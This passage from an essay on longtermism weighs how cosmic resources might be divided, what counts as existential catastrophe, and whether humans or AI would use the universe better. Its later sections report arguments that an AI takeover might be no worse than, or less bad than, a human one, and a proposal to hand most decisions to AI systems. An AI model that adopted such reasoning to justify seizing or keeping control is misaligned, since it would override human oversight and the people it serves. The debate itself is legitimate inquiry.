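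Our universe seems to be the poorer kind. Dai suggests that someone torn between utilitarian and other values might act as though those values had made such a deal, and so give astronomical waste little weight here. But nobody made the deal, and a person with linear values has no other reason to care less, because losing 10^22 stars is equally bad whatever exists elsewhere.

In a later essay, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai asks whether humanity could affect richer universes. If ours is a simulation run in one of them, our descendants might find a way out or persuade the operators to release them. Superintelligent beings there might also work out what we would decide and act on it. Humanity's successors would use some fraction of their resources to investigate these possibilities, and a small share of the universe might be enough. Clear thinking would then matter more than holding more territory,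 and Dai wants AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical mistakes.

This is very speculative, and Dai isn't sure whether it is a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly fictional. The argument gives people a reason to keep the option open, but hardly justifies giving up galaxies known to exist.

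### Is permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe?

A small share can be a large loss under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a drastic loss of potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of how much potential has to be lost. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a future of almost no value, in which AI keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people conserve giant pandas, as such a loss. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* notes that the term normally covers getting stuck without further progress, even if billions of people have good lives.

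Greaves makes the definition more exact by asking how much of the future's expected value an event removes:

**fraction lost = (E₀ − E₁) / (E₀ − Eₓ)**

One proposed definition calls an event an existential catastrophe if (E₀ − E₁)/(E₀ − Eₓ) is large, where E₀ is the expected value before the event, E₁ is the expected value given that it happens, and Eₓ is the value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. This definition is meant to improve on asking whether the best possible future is still open, because even a nearly permanent dictatorship might leave a 1% chance of escape.

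Nesov's odds were 2% for a significant part of the endowment, 77% for permanent disempowerment, 20% for extinction and 1% for something worse. Suppose "a significant part" means everything, disempowerment means one galaxy, and the last two outcomes are worth nothing.

| Values | Expected value beforehand | Value if humanity gets one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2% | 5 × 10^-11 |
| Logarithmic | 43% | 53% |
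| Low ceiling | 79% | almost 100% |

With linear values, learning that humanity would get one galaxy would mean losing nearly all the expected value, so disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe. With either of the others, the same news would be good because it would rule out extinction. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about whether the most likely outcome is a disaster.

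*Democratising Risk* calls the popular definitions "techno-utopian" and links them to the idea of an overwhelming duty to realise humanity's potential, by exceptional actions if necessary. The paper is right that the word "potential" conceals a disputed judgement about value. But someone can accept the definition without accepting the duty. They can call the loss of the galaxies a catastrophe and still think some ways of preventing it would be wrong.

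For linear values, a share of one galaxy is a "drastic" loss by any threshold, so the exact meaning of the word matters only for larger shares. Greaves thinks a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. Ord leaves the threshold vague in *The Precipice* but says that very little of humanity's potential must remain. Others would count a loss of 10% as an existential catastrophe. If humanity could have had everything but gave 40% to AI systems in a peace agreement, that would be an existential catastrophe only by the 10% standard.

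Any fixed threshold can lead to bad choices if people ignore the losses below it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% worse forever. Someone who only wanted to minimise existential risk would create it, even though that would reduce the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it could be. The paper focuses instead on any event whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If value is linear in resources, a deal that gave away 1% of the endowment would easily qualify.

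Using one word for every bad outcome also mixes warnings about extinction with the subtler dispute over disempowerment. *Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong post, argues for keeping the two separate, and distinguishes both outcomes from eutopia, a future in which things go very well. People with any of the values in the table can agree that extinction would be terrible, but only some of them have a reason to regret losing the other 20 billion galaxies.

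## Does the size of the share matter more than how it is used?

A civilisation that held the whole endowment and used it badly could create less value than one that held a tenth of it and used it well. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, whether the share or the quality of use deserves more attention depends on how far each is from its maximum and how easily people could change it.

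In this table, quality of use means the value a holder gets from each unit of resources, as a percentage of the most anyone could get from it.

| Share of resources | Quality of use | Value, as a fraction of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | −1% | −1% |

The civilisation in the first row cannot gain any more territory, but it could make its future up to a hundred times better by using what it has well. The civilisation in the last row would do better with a smaller share.

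But good use can't make up for a tiny share. Using the whole endowment at a millionth of its potential would still be worth 20,000 times as much as using one galaxy perfectly.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier figure of below 1%. If he is right, removing a 20% risk of extinction would raise the expected value of the future by a quarter, but using resources better, so that this figure rises from 5% to 10%, would double it. In *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes this essay, MacAskill treats value as a product of several factors, which helps to explain the low estimate. If five things matter and a civilisation does half as well as possible on each, it gets only 3% of the maximum.

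### How much better are the best uses?

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the invented word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only thing that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. The paper examines a claim it calls "extremity of the best", that valorium is far better than almost anything else people are likely to make:

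**average value of ordinary good uses < 1/1000 × average value of the best uses**

Both averages are per unit of resources. The best uses are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use anyone is likely to find. The ordinary good uses are likely uses that do some good but fall clearly short of the top 0.1%. If the claim is true, a rich and pleasant civilisation that never aimed at valorium would probably achieve less than a thousandth of what it could.

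The claim should be judged by what future people are likely to do, which is a minute fraction of what they could do. It does not follow from the fact that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Nearly every possible arrangement also fails to be a working car, yet people still make working cars.

Reports of extreme experiences provide some evidence for the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity keeps rising that steeply, the best possible experiences could be vastly better than ordinary ones.

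Research on perception gives some evidence that value does not rise in proportion to resources. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. If so, each doubling of the stimulus would add only a fixed amount of pleasure. But this may apply only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby may be many times better than eating ice cream.

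People can also test their own judgement by choosing between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience physically possible followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years seems to think the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times better than the best moments they have had. The choice involves no gamble, so a dislike of risk can't explain the answer, though difficulty imagining such an experience might. There was also no evolutionary pressure to make human joy as intense as it could be. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may be why terrible pain is much easier to produce than intense joy.

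All this evidence concerns pleasure. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. The paper concludes that we should remain agnostic, which seems fair because the evidence comes from human brains and the claim is about minds that nobody has built.

### When different groups hold different regions

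A future shared among groups with different aims need not be either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. Its total value is the sum of what each group achieves:

**V = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …**

where each s is a group's share of the resources and each v is how well it uses them. Suppose the best uses really are a thousand times better than the others, and only some groups pursue them.

| Share held by groups that pursue the best uses | Total value |
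|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 100% |

The future could therefore have any value from almost nothing to the maximum. Moving one percentage point of the resources to the groups with the best aims adds about 1% of the maximum value, which nearly doubles the total if those groups started with 1% of the resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that slightly increasing the representation of better moral views when settlement begins could be very valuable, even though it would not prevent an existential catastrophe.

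Every group thinks its own aims are best, so the same reasoning could encourage everybody to grab power. Forethought replies that this would achieve little for most people. In its example, someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future by only about a millionth of the maximum. If people tend to agree after reflection, helping everyone to reflect is likely to do more. The reply is much weaker for a head of state or the owner of a leading AI company, who might realistically gain a large share of the world's power.

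Dividing resources doesn't by itself raise the expected value. If one person in ten would use the endowment perfectly and the others would waste it, a sole ruler chosen at random has a 10% chance of achieving its full value, while equal division guarantees 10% of that value. *How to make the future better* argues that a country should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it. That is right for a country that wants prosperity and security, but the two are equally good if value is proportional to resources. Division has an advantage because the groups can trade with each other.

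### Would very rich people turn to moral aims?

Hardly anyone today spends most of their money on making the world better, but that could change if everyone became millions of times richer. People might turn to moral causes once spending more on themselves did little for them, like the rather selfish person in the last section who gave away 99.9999%.

A reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong objects that people are never satisfied. Nobody would have called air conditioning a basic need two hundred years ago, and a billionaire today may see staff to clean a mansion as one. But even if selfish wants never run out, the argument holds as long as the returns to selfish spending fall faster than the returns to moral spending. They do if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, as the reader suggests.

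The argument fails for people whose selfish wants are linear. Someone may want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or may want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Wanting to be richer than everyone else can also lead to unlimited use of resources if at least two people want it, because they would never stop trying to overtake each other. A single person with that aim would stop once they were ahead.

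Present behaviour gives the argument little support. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful, noting that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism. Both could be right, since someone can promise most of a fortune to charity and still give little each year.

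Even generous people might have the wrong ideals. Someone who used a galaxy's resources to build temples to a favourite god would be pursuing a moral aim that more resources could always further, but might create almost nothing of value. Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that cause many of today's moral disagreements. But politicians usually choose advisers who already share their outlook, and people may do the same with AI.

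Reflection might also drive people apart, since small differences in how they reflect could grow into large disagreements over time. Forethought thinks general agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who agree that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, and nothing would lead them to the same answer.

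Altruists' share of the world's wealth could grow, because people who care about future generations have more reason to save. But selfish people who expect to live for millions of years would have the same reason, and space might be divided up before the savers' share had grown much.

### Trade between people who want different things

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) argues that people with conflicting moral views can cooperate in ways that improve the outcome by both their standards. For example, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not dropping litter, and each will think the world has improved.

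The gains from trade could be far larger in space. Suppose most people want a happy, ordinary society and a minority wants as many flourishing lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, so each would get nearly everything it wanted. In the comments on the EA Forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Greenblatt imagines that 90% of people, weighted by wealth, compete for status and 10% want to use vast amounts of computation for good. The status-seekers might bid for land on Earth or the most impressive stars, so the others could buy most of the computing power cheaply. If value grows in proportion to the resources used for good, such trade could raise the value of the future from 10% of the maximum to almost 100%.

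This works because the two sides want different things. Two groups that want as much matter as possible have much less to offer each other. They might still gain by agreeing to create something both value, such as minds that are blissful and wise. If this achieved 80% of what each side wanted, both would prefer it to splitting the resources in half. But if each group wants every star to honour its own god, they can't combine their aims, even though their values look very similar.

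How much supporters of the best moral view gain therefore depends on how many other people also want unlimited resources. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose values are close to linear as in the whole population. If 1% of people were altruists and everyone with modest wants sold their distant galaxies, altruists might end up with about 10% of the endowment, though they would still have to agree on what to do with it.

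Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Suppose a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit used in the best way does good. If people then used 1% of resources to carry out threats, the harm would cancel all the good that the other 99% could do. Altruists might also lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat, and Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion.

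Majority rule could block trade by banning whatever only a minority wanted. Waiting to bargain could also make trade harder. People today might give up distant galaxies in return for long, comfortable lives, but once they were rich enough to have those anyway, more galaxies might be the only thing left to offer them. This is a reason to agree on a division early, and it conflicts with the case for temporary rules that leave the decision to wiser people later.

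### Would AI systems use the resources worse?

Suppose humans would achieve 5% of the endowment's potential value, and AI systems that seized it would achieve 1%. The takeover would then destroy 80% of the value humans would have created, rather than all of it. If the AI systems achieved more than 5%, the takeover would increase the total value, however bad it was for the people alive at the time.

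Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that a total utilitarian should have no strong view about whether humans or unaligned AIs would do better. Few people are utilitarians, and few want to create new conscious beings for their own sake. Most would rather preserve wild places than cover them with data centres full of happy minds. AI systems that learned from human writing would share many human moral concepts and might well be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and people. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy making them, as a person might enjoy owning a luxury watch. Barnett accepts that alignment is much more clearly good for people who already exist.

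Greenblatt replies that nearly all the value in the future will come from beings who deliberately try to create it, rather than from the side effects of work or consumption. He expects thoughtful humans to converge on views closer to his own than AI systems would. Even an AI that set out to create good experiences might choose ones that are, by his standards, one-hundredth as valuable for the same computing power. Barnett answers that an AI that makes itself happy creates as much value as one that makes somebody else happy. This is true for each happy mind, but a selfish owner has little reason to create billions of other happy minds.

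Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks people well disposed towards any AI successor are picturing something like their own children. He says it would be just as realistic to picture an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space and maximising its equivalent of profit. But he doesn't think every successor with its own aims would be worthless. He has discussed creating a civilisation by simulated evolution and handing it control if tests showed it would treat others equally well.

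Greenblatt and Christiano have the stronger argument about averages. Some humans already want to use cosmic resources for the good of others, and trade could greatly increase their influence. Nobody knows whether any AI that took over would want to do the same. But an average over all humans is the wrong comparison if one person has seized power.

Davidson compares human and AI takeover in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). Anyone able to seize control of the world is unusually likely to be narcissistic, ruthless or sadistic, and might torture people out of revenge, which an AI with strange aims would have no reason to do. Evolution often rewarded human cruelty, whereas AI developers try to reward only good behaviour. A human ruler might also mishandle threats or dangerous technology, unless they took advice from AI.

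There are also good reasons to think an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. It would show that training had failed in at least one important way. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success more than kindness, and an AI trained this way might fill the universe with projects that no human would value. A human ruler who had everything they wanted would also have less reason to mistreat people. Davidson still tentatively leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad. Several readers on LessWrong disagree. One argues that an AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, and that people under even a terrible human ruler would keep some chance of a better future. That chance is smaller if AI can keep the ruler alive and in power forever.

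According to *How to make the future better*, the values developers give AI could determine whether a system that took over made paperclips, tortured simulated enemies or built a flourishing civilisation of its own. Work on those values could therefore improve the future even if efforts to keep AI under human control failed.

People could also hand over control deliberately. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving most important decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their minds for good reasons. The AIs would first have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and show strong evidence that they weren't scheming. Existing human values could govern the space near Earth, while the AIs would put distant resources to the best use they could find. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that without a handover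 people would get less than 1% of the best possible value. But under this plan one moral mistake could affect almost every galaxy, whereas dividing the resources among many groups would limit the damage.

Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human, while others hope for worthy successors who are very different from us. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility that these two groups could trade as well. The same split between near and far space might satisfy both, but only if those who want a human future don't mind what happens in galaxies they will never see.

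### The case against expanding at all

Settlement could spread suffering as easily as happiness. Settlers might take wild animals to new planets, where most would starve or be eaten young. They might also create digital workers that felt pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to guide behaviour. If g is the fraction of resources that people put to the best use, b is the fraction that creates intense suffering, and w is how many times worse such suffering is than the best use is good, expansion does more good than harm when

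**g > w × b**

With g at 5% and w at 10, expansion becomes harmful once more than 0.5% of resources go to suffering. People who give much more weight to suffering would set the limit far lower. One reason for hope is that many people may try to do good, while *Beyond Existential Risk* expects far fewer to try to do as much harm as possible. But much of the suffering on farms today comes from indifference rather than intent.

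The political scientist Daniel Deudney objects to settlement mainly because he thinks it could destroy humanity. In his book *Dark Skies*, he argues that people should not settle space at all, or at least not for several centuries. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply by Al Globus, lists six dangers that Deudney expects:

- wars between worlds whose inhabitants feel little in common
- asteroids deliberately steered into Earth
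- the collapse of treaties that restrain nuclear and other dangerous technologies
- a totalitarian government on Earth, formed in response to threats from space
- new human species that might exterminate the old one
- disasters that nobody can foresee, as more groups experiment with new technology

*Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* adds that distant colonies could build unfriendly AI and that Earth couldn't stop them. According to Perkovich (2022), Deudney still favours some uses of space, in an "Earth-centered" programme that includes work on nuclear security.

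Globus objects that Deudney never compares these dangers with those of staying on Earth, where a nuclear war, an engineered disease or a large asteroid could kill everyone. Settlements could survive such a disaster and help Earth recover. He also thinks asteroids make poor weapons. Hitting a planet is much harder than missing it, a chance to hit a particular target may not come for centuries, and astronomers would probably notice the asteroid changing course. Nuclear missiles are easier to aim and hide. A blog review, also called *Dark Skies* (2023), praises much of Deudney's scholarship but finds little support for the prediction that his policies would turn out better.

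Globus's reply is convincing on asteroids and other disasters confined to one planet. It is much less convincing on hostile superintelligence, which could follow people to their settlements, and it does not address whether the settlements themselves might be cruel. Refusing to expand might not prevent cruelty, though. Launching probes could take so little energy that refusal would work only if everyone capable of launching them held back, and the one who didn't might be the person least troubled by suffering. Other civilisations might also take the galaxies that humanity left alone. People who fear a cruel future could therefore do more by insisting on safeguards against cruelty before the first launch.

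Deudney's milder proposal, to wait several centuries, is easier to defend. A delay of 500 years would put only one reachable galaxy in ten million out of reach, and people could use the time to find out whether they could settle other worlds without causing widespread suffering there. But they would spend those centuries without the refuge that Globus wants.
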